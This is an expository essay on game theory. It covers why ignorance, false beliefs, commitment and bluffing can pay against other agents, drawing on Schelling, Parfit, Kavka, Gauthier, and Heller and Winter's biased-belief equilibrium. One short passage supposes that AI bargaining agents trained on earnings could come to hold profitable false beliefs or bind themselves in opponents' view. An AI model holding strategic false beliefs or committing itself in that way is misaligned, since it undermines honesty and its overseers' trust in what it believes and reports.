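# The strategic value of ignorance and false belief among interacting agents

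## Why a less accurate belief can earn more against other agents

An agent that deals with other agents can sometimes earn more by knowing less or by believing something false. The others act on what they think it knows and believes, so its ignorance or error can lead them to give way when they would otherwise have pressed. Economists have discussed this effect at least since Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described negotiators who gain by being unable to concede. Stating the effect exactly requires a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

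### The game of Chicken

Ada and Ben drive toward each other on a road with room for one car. Each can hold course or yield. The table gives Ada's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben holds | Ben yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada holds** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Ada yields** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

These numbers are material payoffs, which are what each driver actually gains or loses, regardless of what the driver believed. The difference between actual and believed payoffs will matter only once one of the drivers is wrong about the table.

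A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what it believes the others will do. If Ada believes that Ben will hold, her best response is to yield, which gets her 1 instead of 0. If she believes he will yield, her best response is to hold, which gets her 4 instead of 3. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody would gain by switching alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria: Ada holds and Ben yields, or Ben holds and Ada yields. Each driver prefers the one in which the other yields, and the payoffs don't determine which one will occur. Both yielding, for 3 each, is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 4 by holding instead.

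In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random with the same probabilities. Suppose Ben holds with probability p. Ada expects 4(1 − p) from holding and p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, from yielding, and these are equal when p is 1/2. She does better to yield if Ben holds more often than that and to hold if he holds less often. Likewise, Ben is indifferent only when Ada holds half the time. So each holds with probability 1/2, and all four cells of the table are equally likely. One meeting in four ends in a crash, and each driver expects (0 + 4 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.

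The last term is commitment, a step that removes or penalises an agent's own later options, so that others must take the remaining course as given. If Ada's steering locks and Ben sees this, he can only crash or yield, so he yields and she gets 4. An agent's first-mover payoff, which economists also call the Stackelberg payoff, is what it earns when it can fix its action first and the other then gives its best response. In Chicken it is 4.

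### What information is worth to someone acting alone

Now suppose that Ada faces a boulder instead of Ben, and that it blocks the road with probability 1/2. Holding still gives her 4 if the road is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while yielding gives her 3 and 1. If she must choose without looking, she expects 2 either way. If she can look first, she holds when the road is clear and yields when it is blocked, which raises her expected payoff by half a point, to 2.5.

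A free observation can never have negative value for a lone decision maker, because she can still do whatever she would have done without it, and she can now choose a different act for each thing she might see instead of one act for all of them. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces its forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

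Good's proof puts this into an inequality. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected payoff that comes from the cases in which she observes k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left side she chooses the best act for each observation, and on the right she chooses one act for all observations. With the boulder, the left side is 2 (hold when clear) plus 0.5 (yield when blocked), or 2.5, and the right side is 2. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever she sees.

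David Blackwell had reached a broader result about whole sources of information. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person can achieve with it any expected loss that she could achieve with the other. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves that this holds exactly when the less informative experiment's results could be produced by scrambling the other's at random, in a way that does not depend on the true state of the world. Adding noise to what a lone decision maker sees therefore never helps her.

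Both results assume that making the observation does not change what the payoff depends on, which is true for boulders.

### The same information against a driver who reacts

Ben is driving again, but he now chooses first and knows that Ada will see his choice before she makes hers. If he holds, her best response is to yield, and he gets 4. If he yields, her best response is to hold, and he gets 1. So he holds, she yields, and she gets 1. Her expected payoff was 2 when he knew that she could not see his move.

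Ada sees as well as she did with the boulder and uses what she sees perfectly, but Ben now holds every time because she can see. Had he gone on holding half the time, seeing his move would have raised her payoff to 2.5, as it did before. She could announce that she will hold whatever he does, but he knows she won't, because once he has held, holding would give her 0 instead of 1. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, base their explanation mainly on the fact that a player who moves second cannot credibly ignore what she has seen. The lone decision maker's guarantee came from her freedom to ignore the evidence, which is worth little in a game unless the other player believes she will use it.

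Bertschinger and colleagues point out that the effect of extra information is hard to measure when the original game has several equilibria, because there is no single starting payoff to compare against. This is only a minor problem in Chicken. Ada gets 4, 2 or 1 without seeing Ben's move, depending on the equilibrium, and 1 when she sees it, so seeing it cannot help her.

Two firms with equal costs choose how much of a good to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so that the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total. If the firms choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for each to make 4 units and earn 16. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best response is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. Seeing the leader's output therefore lowers the follower's profit from 16 to 9.

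Abraham Neyman raises a deeper objection in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991). He argues that it is a mistake to compare the equilibria of two different games, one with the information and one without. Both situations should be modeled as parts of a single larger game, in which a player cannot end up worse off when only her own information improves. In Chicken, for example, suppose Ada can see Ben's move but he is sure that she can't. He holds half the time, and she gets 2.5. Now suppose he is sure that she can see his move, but she can't. He holds, and the best she can do is yield and get 1, which is also what she would get if she could see. So Ada is hurt by Ben's belief that she can see his move, but never by seeing it, whatever he believes.

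This does not remove the effect, because in practice an agent that acquires information often cannot stop others from learning that it has. It does show the importance of observability, meaning how likely the other side is to detect an agent's real beliefs, preferences or commitments. Even a modest suspicion that Ada can see Ben's move is enough to remove the benefit of her not seeing it. Suppose Ben thinks she can see it with probability s. If she can, holding earns him 3 more than yielding. If she cannot, holding earns him at most 1 less, and only when she is certain to hold. He should therefore always hold when 3s exceeds 1 − s, which happens when s is above one in four. Below that point there is still an equilibrium in which he holds half the time, and Ada expects 2 if she cannot see his move and 2.5 if she can. Above it she gets 1 either way, so she gains nothing from being unable to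 see. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* reaches a related conclusion for a wider class of games. Free information can have negative value, but its value need not be negative once one drops the assumption that everyone knows what everyone knows.

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, collect examples in which information helps every player, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who does not, or harms both. They find an exception in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Under certain conditions, extra information in these games never hurts the player who receives it. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff is the most she can guarantee herself against the worst the opponent might do, and extra information cannot reduce that guarantee. Chicken is different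 because Ada and Ben both want to avoid the crash, and Ben can exploit Ada's wish to avoid it. Bassan and colleagues also describe, in *Positive value of information in games*, a general class of games in which more information benefits everyone. But Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost any game has some small change to its set-up that leaves a player with less information and a higher payoff, if there are no limits on which changes are allowed. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the changes people can actually make will have this effect.

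### Not knowing, being wrong, being bound, and pretending

Kornhauser, in an essay on deliberate ignorance, notes that "ignorance" can mean having no belief, having an unjustified one, disregarding a fact, or acting on something one knows to be false. For bargaining and conflict, it is more useful to divide cases by what the other side must notice. The table gives Ada's expected material payoff in each case. Except in the first row, the two drivers move at the same time, and Ben holds half the time if he thinks he faces an ordinary opponent.

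| Ada's condition | Ben is aware of it | Ben is unaware of it |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot see his move | 2 | 1 |
| She wrongly believes that a crash would pay her 2 | 4 | 2 |
| She has bound herself to hold | 4 | 2 |
| She only pretends to be bound or mistaken | 2 | 4 |

Strategic ignorance means lacking or refusing information because others treat an uninformed agent differently. The unsighted Ada is not mistaken about anything. She knows the payoffs and rightly believes that Ben is as likely to hold as to yield. Her belief is less accurate only in being vaguer than it could be. For her ignorance to help her, Ben has to know about it, because he always holds against anyone he believes is watching.

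A false belief can earn an agent more than a true one if the agent acts on it and others know that it will. Suppose Ada wrongly thinks her car is so solid that a crash would leave her with 2 instead of 0. Holding then looks better to her whatever Ben does, because she expects 4 instead of 3 if he yields and 2 instead of 1 if he holds. Ben knows that she thinks this, so he yields and she gets 4. Since they don't crash, she doesn't discover her mistake. If Ben doesn't know what she believes, he still holds half the time, and she averages 2, the same as she would with accurate beliefs. If Ben makes the same mistake about his own car, both hold, each expecting 2 and getting 0.

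Binding oneself changes one's options but not one's beliefs. A bound Ada still knows that her payoff from a crash is 0. She might have disabled her steering, or promised a third party a forfeit of more than 1 if she yields, which makes yielding worse than crashing. Ben must learn of this before he makes his own choice. If he learns too late, he holds half the time, as he would against anyone, and they crash whenever he does because she can no longer yield. If he has bound himself to hold in the meantime, the collision is certain. If he learns in time, he yields to a bound driver just as he would to a deluded one, because neither will yield to him. This raises the question of whether an agent that can bind itself has any use for a false belief.

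A feigned belief is one that an agent displays but does not use when it chooses, and a bluff is the standard case. Pretence helps Ada only if Ben fails to recognise it, whereas the first three conditions help her only if he recognises them for what they are. If Ada bluffs and Ben holds anyway, she yields and gets 1, where a deluded or bound Ada would have crashed. Being able to yield makes bluffing attractive, but it also gives Ben a reason to doubt her. A sighted Ada can also pretend to be unsighted, which gets her 2.5 if Ben believes her and 1 if he does not. Schelling observed that true things are easier to prove than false ones, so anyone who wants to seem unable to yield has some reason to make it true, through either a real commitment or a real mistake.

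### Why the question arises for AI agents

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. When two of them bargain or compete, their developers can choose most of what human negotiators must take as fixed. A developer decides what the agent can observe, can run identical copies of it in thousands of dealings, and could in principle show its instructions or internal workings to the other side. Schelling noted that a bargaining agent strengthens its principal's position when its instructions are hard to change and the other party can see that they are. Software might meet both conditions better than a human envoy can. Training that rewards an agent for what it earns, whether or not its beliefs are true, could favour a profitable error that nobody intended. If both agents can bind themselves, each has a reason to do so first, which in Chicken risks the outcome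 where both get 0.

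## Schelling's arguments: binding oneself, not knowing, and threats

The idea that an agent can gain by limiting its own choices comes from a problem about haggling in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining*. Two people would both rather strike a deal than walk away, and each knows this about the other. Whatever price they settle on, at least one of them would have accepted something worse, and the other knows it, so neither can name a limit and expect to be believed. Schelling's paradoxical solution is that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. A negotiator who can always concede a little more will come under pressure to do so, but if he can no longer concede, the other side must choose between his terms and no deal.

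### A bet on the price of a house

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000, which the seller would accept if he could get no more. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit won't persuade him. The buyer likes the house because it is near his business, so he could make the claim true by moving the business, but then the house would be worth only $16,000 to him and he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse. The seller can see this and sells at $16,000.

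To fix the price at $16,000, the forfeit has to be at least the $4,000 that the buyer hopes to gain. With a forfeit of only $3,000, the buyer would still break even at $17,000, so the seller could hold out for nearly that much. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game in which one player needs a penalty of more than 3 to make a threat believable and the other needs more than 4. If the only available penalty lies between the two, the first player wins, because the second cannot subject himself to a large enough penalty.

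The buyer believes nothing false at any point. He still knows that the house is worth $20,000 to him, and he has only made it expensive to act on that knowledge. But the bet works only under four conditions, which are easy to miss because the story supplies them:

1. The other side notices. The seller has to see the contract and understand it, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing.
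2. The other side can still adjust. A seller who hears of the bet after selling to someone else hears of it too late.
3. The other side has not bound itself first. If the seller has already tied himself to $19,000, no price will suit them both.
4. The device does not misfire. The buyer may have misjudged what the seller can accept, or the seller may refuse out of spite.

Schelling points out another way the bet can fail. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Once he accepts, the haggling resumes. The bet has only moved the negotiation to the third party, and it holds to the extent that he is hard to reach. Bets with many people would hold better, because the seller would have to buy them all off.

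### Agents and reputations

A buyer who has nobody to bet with can send an agent instead. Suppose a board of directors authorises the agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Even if the seller gets the agent to admit that the house would be a bargain at $18,000, the agent still cannot pay more. Schelling sees the same pattern when the US government negotiates over tariffs under a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change. He therefore doubts the standard advice to pick good negotiators and give them full authority. But nobody can correct the agent's instructions during the negotiation, so if the seller really needs $17,000, a sale that would have suited both sides falls through.

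An agent can also help the person he represents by having different incentives. A motorist who settles a claim out of court cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as his insurance company can, because the company has a reputation to protect in future claims.

One of Schelling's examples involves beliefs that may be false. Before a wage negotiation, union officials who want $2 an hour tell the members that management could easily pay it, and perhaps even that any negotiator who comes back with less must be incompetent. The officials can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their posts if they settled for $1.60. This holds whether or not management can afford $2. If the members are mistaken, the officials know it and benefit from the mistake. A binding vote of the members would commit the officials just as well.

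A bargainer can commit itself without a contract by staking its reputation. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others, an argument that an employer with a single plant cannot make. The union's reputation suffers only if outsiders learn both its opening demand and the final settlement, so the employer can weaken the commitment by insisting on secret talks. The employer can also make the settlement hard to compare with the demand, for example by replacing part of the wage with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly figure. The union can then retreat without visibly breaking its word, and because the employer knows this, it has less reason to believe that the union will stand firm.

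### Being out of reach, and not knowing

If the house buyer and seller bargain by post, with offers that become binding when signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible positions. Schelling argues that the advantage may go to the one who cannot receive mail, provided the other knows this. No letter can deter him from signing, so the other has to hold back.

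Schelling makes his claim about ignorance in the same passage. If commitments depend on special ceremonies, someone who doesn't understand the other side's ceremonies may do better than someone who does, but only "if the ignorance is fully appreciated". The other party then realises that swearing an oath will have no effect on this person, and that only he can prevent deadlock, by holding back. The other party must know of the ignorance before he swears, but the ignorant party need not believe anything false. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (2011) reports a test that confirms Schelling's conjecture.

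In the 1960 book, Schelling describes how this fails when the other side wrongly thinks its threats are getting through. Soldiers from outside a town can quell a riot more easily than the local police, partly because the crowd cannot threaten them with trouble after the riot ends. But if the rioters wrongly think the soldiers are receiving their threats, they may commit themselves to those threats and then have to carry them out, which leaves everyone worse off. Schelling therefore wants the soldiers to look impassive as well as be strangers, catching no one's eye and behaving as though they couldn't tell one rioter from another.

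A secret ballot protects voters from threats because there is no point in threatening a voter who can't prove how he voted. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to reveal their ballots, a thug could demand that they do so. This protection is more reliable than one that depends on someone's error, because it works even though the voter knows how he voted and the thug knows the rules.

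### Threats and genuine disbelief

A commitment like the house buyer's fixes one's own position, while a threat fixes one's reply to somebody else's move. When Ben moves first in Chicken and Ada sees his move, her threat to hold fails because he knows she won't carry it out. If she could bind herself beforehand to hold whenever he holds, he would yield and she would get 4 instead of 1. Schelling is interested in threats of this sort, which the threatener has no incentive to carry out and makes because he expects that he won't have to.

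Schelling lists several ways to make threats believable. The threatener can change his real incentives by staking his reputation, by signing a contract with a third party, or by handing the matter to an agent who is paid to carry out threats and bears none of the damage. He can also work on the victim's beliefs, either by bluffing that the damage to himself would be small or by pretending that he wrongly believes it would be small, so that the victim expects him to carry out the threat. Ada really did make this mistake when she thought her car could survive the crash.

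Schelling suggests that people facing a threat can try to look too stubborn or too dim to respond to it, but "best of all may be genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", because real disbelief or stubbornness is more convincing than pretence. This is the essay's most direct argument for a real false belief over a feigned one. Schelling warns, however, that if the disbelief fails to deter the threatener and he commits himself anyway, both sides lose. The disbelief must also be apparent before he commits himself, not only when his messenger arrives.

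Schelling compares real disbelief with pretended disbelief, but binding oneself can be as convincing as real disbelief. It does not require underestimating what a threat could do to oneself. If a police officer writes the licence number on a numbered ticket, which he cannot erase, before speaking to the driver, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him. Similarly, some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the lock.

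A false belief is more useful where people lack such devices, and Schelling remarks that there is no simple, universal way for people or nations to commit themselves. He imagines a society in which only some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have the advantage. When a member swears to pay no more than $16,000, his offer is final, whereas an outsider who says $19,000 is only bargaining. Schelling allows that the words may not really bind anyone, as long as the members believe that they do. The superstition then commits members as an enforceable contract would, and outsiders who know better can copy them only by pretending to share it. The four conditions still apply, and two believers who swear to different prices reach the same deadlock as two letter-writers.

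### Parfit's robber

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling lists several defences against extortion, including hiding in a remote place, having one's assets legally frozen, breaking the hand that signs the cheques, and drugging one's own brain. The philosopher Parfit (1984) based a story on the drug in *Reasons and Persons*.

A robber tells a man to open his safe within five minutes, or he will shoot the man's children one by one. The police are on their way but need fifteen minutes. If the man hands over the gold, the robber has a reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show he is serious. So the man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He reels about the room, says he loves his children and therefore wants the robber to kill them, and begs for more when the robber tortures him. Threats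 can no longer make him open the safe. The robber's best course is to flee, and he also has less reason to kill a witness who is too irrational to note down his number plate.

Parfit uses the story to show that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a motive that was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. While the robber is in the house, the man would be foolish to take an antidote, yet what he does under the drug is irrational. A rational person can therefore have good reason to make himself irrational for a while, though his acts in that state are still irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. The drug helps because it takes effect at once, in full view of the robber, and soon wears off, so the case does not show that irrational people do better in general.

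The man's delirium does not depend on any particular false belief either, such as a belief that bullets are harmless. The drug breaks the connection between what he cares about and what he does. A time lock on the safe would have broken the connection that mattered to the robber, because the owner could not have opened the safe however much he wanted to. But the lock would not have made him a worse witness, so it would have given him only part of the drug's protection.

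The drug works even though the father takes it after the robber has threatened him, which looks at odds with Schelling's rule that disbelief must come before the threat. It works because the robber has not bound himself to anything. He has no reputation at stake and loses nothing by leaving, so he can still adjust. A robber who had to shoot to keep his standing with a gang might shoot anyway, and so might one who thought the raving was an act. The father might also hurt the children himself before the police come, though Parfit judges this risk small because the father has no gun.

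### Intending what one would not do

The man in Parfit's story wants to be immune to a threat, whereas someone who relies on deterrence (preventing an act by making its consequences look bad enough) has to make a threat and mean it. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) examines a nation that sees nuclear retaliation as the only way to stop its rival from attacking. The threat will work if it is sincere, but spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The nation also recognises that if it were attacked, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race.

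Kavka draws three conclusions that all sound absurd. First, the nation is right to form an intention to do something it knows would be wrong. Second, a rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, because anyone who intends an act despite conclusive reasons against it is either not good or not rational. Third, such an agent would therefore be right to try to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives.

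The main reply, from the philosopher Anthony Kenny and others, rejects the first conclusion. They hold that intending what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong, however useful the intention. Kavka answers that this seems obvious only because intentions normally matter through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention affects other people directly, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place. This is a good answer to anyone who agrees that preventing an enormous harm can justify a small risk of doing something terrible. Kavka assumes this and accepts that a strict enough moralist will disagree.

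If only payoffs matter, the second conclusion is the troublesome one, because it implies that a threatener cannot become sincere simply by deciding to. The same difficulty arises when the reasons against retaliating are selfish. Kavka thinks that a good agent must change the facts of his situation, his beliefs about them, or the weight he gives to his reasons. The nation can bind itself by changing the facts, passing control of its weapons to people known to be eager to punish or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka counts one's own altered future self as a third kind of retaliator, so a distorted outlook is needed only if the defender can neither delegate nor bluff. A machine is easier to arrange than a change of character, but the rival has to know about it, and it will also fire on a false alarm.

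### Whether it is rational to carry out the threat

David Gauthier, in a 1984 paper on deterrence, rejected the idea that carrying out such a threat must be irrational. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's reasoning. Sometimes intending an act maximises an agent's expected payoff even though performing it would not. Gauthier argues that the intention is then rational, and that if the intention is rational, so is the act.

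Suppose that peace is worth 10 to a defender, giving in after an attack is worth 4, and mutual ruin is worth 0. If the other side expects him to give in, it attacks half the time, and his expected payoff is 7. If it knows that he would retaliate, it attacks one time in ten, and his expected payoff rises to 9. With these payoffs, intending to retaliate is worthwhile whenever it cuts the chance of attack by more than 40 per cent. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating gets him 0 and giving in gets him 4. By Gauthier's reasoning he should still retaliate, because that is what he rationally intended. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), describes Kenny's view, that the defender should never have formed the intention, and Gauthier's, that he should act on it, as the two ways out of the paradox.

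Parfit gives the main reply to Gauthier in another of his stories. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and makes himself someone who always carries out his threats, which allows him to enslave the other. The slave then becomes someone who always ignores threats by making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The master can see the change and does not want to blow them both up, so the slavery ends. Then the master momentarily forgets this and threatens to destroy the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, and they both die. Acquiring the belief was a good gamble, but Parfit holds that it was false, and that refusing the coconut was irrational because the slave knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one.

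Gauthier was not persuaded, as Parfit (2001) acknowledges in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* before trying again. A defender of Gauthier can say that a person who drops his plan as soon as it works against him never had the plan, and that on an island without secrets he would deter nobody. But this shows only that the disposition is worth having, which Parfit accepts. Brams and Kilgour make the more practical objection that Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if prior commitments guarantee that the retaliator will carry out the threat, and in that case he has no decision left to make when the attack comes. Gauthier (1994) later gave ground, saying in *Assure and Threaten* that his argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier work. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, the 1984 theory covered both assurances of cooperation and threats of retaliation, while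 the 1994 theory covers only assurances.

The island story also shows that a disposition to ignore threats protects someone only while the other side remembers it. The master knew about the slave's new disposition, but he forgot it once, and both died. Parfit assumes that the slave could not have ignored threats without believing, falsely, that it was rational to do so. He adds that it is hard to acquire a belief because it would be useful. One might have to hire a hypnotist, who would also have to make one forget having hired him. A slave who could lock himself into ignoring threats, and let his master see this, would have won the same freedom without deceiving himself, though he too would have died when the master forgot.

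## Models in which false beliefs are an equilibrium

Schelling's oath-taker and Parfit's slave both gain from a belief while the person facing them sees things accurately. But if a false belief helps one side, the other side has the same reason to hold one, and the gain may disappear once both do. Economists have studied this with models in which any player's belief can be wrong. They look for stable combinations of beliefs, in which no player would do better by believing something else.

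### Two firms that overrate demand

In the simultaneous duopoly from the first section, production costs are zero and the price is 12 minus total output. The figures below are an original calculation, not a published result. A firm with bias b wrongly believes that the price is 12 + b minus total output. Each firm knows the other's bias, so it predicts the other's output correctly.

Firm 1 thinks that its profit is q₁(12 + b₁ − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when

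q₁ = (12 + b₁ − q₂)/2.

Firm 2 follows the same rule with the labels swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (12 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3.

The true price is then (12 − b₁ − b₂)/3, and firm 1's material payoff is this price times its output.

| Bias of firm 1, firm 2 | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 2 | 10, 10 |
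| 2.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |

When firm 2 estimates demand accurately, firm 1 earns 18 by overrating demand by 3, exactly what it would earn by moving first. The mistake raises firm 1's profit because firm 2 knows that firm 1 will produce a lot and cuts its own output to 3. If firm 2 kept making 4 units, the mistake would lower firm 1's profit, because firm 1 would make 5.5 units and earn only 13.75.

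If firm 2 has the same bias, firm 1 still earns more with the bias (10) than without it (9). A firm with a bias of 3 earns more than an accurate one against any rival whose bias is below 6. But when both firms have a bias of 3, each earns 10, compared with 16 if both were accurate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it.

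Firm 1's most profitable bias is (12 − b₂)/4, where b₂ is firm 2's bias. It is 3 when firm 2 is accurate and falls as firm 2 overrates demand more. The two biases are best responses to each other only when both are 2.4. Each firm then earns 11.52, and would earn 10.24 if it alone switched to accurate beliefs.

*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) models two traders with private information. An overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would earn if he were rational. Kyle and Wang explain that overconfidence works like a commitment in an ordinary duopoly. For some parameter values, two competing funds both hire overconfident managers in equilibrium, which is a prisoner's dilemma for the funds.

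This contradicts an older argument, which *Overconfidence and Market Performance* traces back at least to Alchian (1950), that people who depart from rationality earn less and so either learn to do better or lose their place to more rational people. This would happen to firm 1 if its rival ignored firm 1's mistake and firm 1 earned 13.75, but it need not happen when the rival adjusts.

### Biased-belief equilibrium

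*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases for two-player games. Each player has a bias function, which maps the opponent's actual behaviour to what the player believes it to be. If Ben holds 60 per cent of the time, for example, Ada might believe he holds 50 per cent of the time. The function must be continuous, so a small change in the opponent's behaviour never causes a jump in the belief.

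The duopoly fits this description, although its firms were wrong about demand. A firm that overestimates demand by 3 produces the same amount as one that estimates demand correctly but underestimates its rival's output by 3 units. The bias function for this error subtracts 3 from the rival's actual output. An accurate player's bias function returns the opponent's actual strategy unchanged. Heller and Winter call a belief "blind" if the function returns the same result whatever the opponent does.

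A biased-belief equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

1. Each player's action is a best response to what that player believes the other is doing.
2. Neither player would gain material payoff from a different bias, given the other's bias.

The last row of the table meets both conditions, even if the firms can choose any bias function and not just a fixed error about demand. Two accurate firms fail the second condition, because either could raise its profit from 16 to 18 by becoming biased. Both firms making 4 units can still be an equilibrium if each has the blind belief that the other will make 4, which it would keep even if the other changed its output. Both beliefs are then true, and a firm that became biased would only hurt itself, because the other would not react. Heller and Winter prove that beliefs of this kind can support any Nash equilibrium, so every game has at least one biased-belief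 equilibrium.

### Why there are three versions

When a player adopts a new bias, the resulting game may have several equilibria, and she may gain in some of them and lose in others. Heller and Winter therefore define three versions of the concept, which differ in how strictly they apply the second condition.

The weak version requires only that the player who switches biases fails to gain in at least one of the new equilibria. In Chicken, this allows both drivers to yield and get 3 each, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each driver has the blind belief that the other holds half the time. Each is then indifferent between holding and yielding, so Ben can yield if Ada has the usual bias and hold if she has any other. With any other bias she would get at most 1, so she has no reason to switch. But the argument requires Ben to treat two kinds of opponent differently while believing that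 they drive in the same way.

The main version excludes such cases. For an outcome to be stable, a player who switches must fail to gain in at least one plausible equilibrium. An equilibrium is implausible if the other player changes his action although he perceives no change in hers and his old action is still a best response. The main version also requires bias functions to be monotone: a player may misjudge the size of the opponent's move but never perceive it as going in the opposite direction. Under these rules, Ben would keep yielding if Ada switched to always holding. She would get 4, so the outcome in which both yield is not stable.

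The strong version also requires monotone functions, and the player who switches must fail to gain in every new equilibrium, plausible or not.

If either restriction in the main version is dropped, the theory rules out very little. Heller and Winter show that without the plausibility requirement, this happens in a large class of games, including all those with two actions per player. In these games, the theory then rules out only outcomes in which a player takes an action that no belief about the opponent could justify, or gets less than she could secure against the most damaging action the opponent could justify.

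Dropping monotonicity instead allows nearly as many outcomes. In the duopoly, the firms could then each make 3 units and share the monopoly profit, earning 18 each. Each firm would have to perceive a rival output of 3 as 6, and any output clearly different from 3 as zero. If one firm expanded, the other would believe it had the market to itself and make 6 units. These beliefs support the cartel, but it is hard to see why else anyone would hold them.

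With both restrictions in place, the cartel is impossible, but Heller and Winter's conditions still allow any equal outputs in the duopoly from 4 to about 5.1 units each, with profits falling from 16 to 9 as output rises. The table's single answer of 2.4 comes from assuming that each firm's error is a fixed amount. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the error much better than its size.

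### Which errors pay

The direction of the false belief depends on how each player responds when the other does more. Heller and Winter define wishful thinking as believing that the opponent's action is better for oneself than it really is. A firm is thinking wishfully, for example, if it underestimates its rival's output. Outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other wants to produce less. Wishful thinking therefore leads a firm to produce more, and its rival responds by producing less. The more wishful firm earns more than its rival, but when both become more wishful, both earn less.

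Prices are usually strategic complements, meaning that when one seller raises its price, the other wants to raise its own. Wishful thinking pays here too, but it raises the two sellers' joint profits instead of lowering them. In one of Heller and Winter's examples, two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them who count the cost of walking as part of the price. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 1 and earn 0.5. There is also a biased-belief equilibrium in which both charge 2 and earn 1, each believing that the other charges 3. The bias function that supports it leads each seller to match the other's real price over a wide range of prices, so undercutting gains nothing. If one seller is more wishful, it earns less than the other here, because it bears more of the cost of keeping prices high.

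*Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) shows how a firm might come to have such a belief without anyone intending it. Two firms test how much more they sell at a discount. The staff tend to offer the discount on slow days, when they have time to put up the signs. A careless analyst who compares sales on discount days with sales on other days concludes that customers hardly respond to price. The firm then charges too much, and so does its competitor in response. The table gives both firms' profits, with firm 1's first.

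| | Firm 2 has a careful analyst | Firm 2 has a careless analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has a careful analyst** | 277, 277 | 351, 287 |
| **Firm 1 has a careless analyst** | 287, 351 | 375, 375 |

As in the output duopoly, each firm earns more with the false belief whatever the other does. Here, though, both firms gain when both are wrong, and their customers are worse off. If firms tend to replace their analysts after a bad year, both are likely to end up with careless ones. A later version, *Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025), presents the same idea in terms of biased analytics algorithms.

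Berman and Heller point out that real firms seem to underestimate how much customers care about price and overestimate how well advertising works, as their model predicts. This is weak evidence for the model, since firms might make the same mistakes simply because careful measurement is difficult, which is one of the usual explanations Berman and Heller mention.

Pessimism can benefit both players in a less common class of games, in which one player's best action rises when the other's action rises, but the other's best action falls when the first's rises. This can happen when one firm sets a price and the other sets a quantity. Heller and Winter give an example in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player gains 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, while the second loses 1 if they match and gains 1 if they don't. Each player also gets 3 if the other chooses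 heads. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities and average 1.5. But if each believes that the other chooses heads only half the time, each is indifferent between heads and tails and can choose heads more often. If both choose heads three times in four, each is too pessimistic about how often the other chooses heads, and they average 2.5 and 2.

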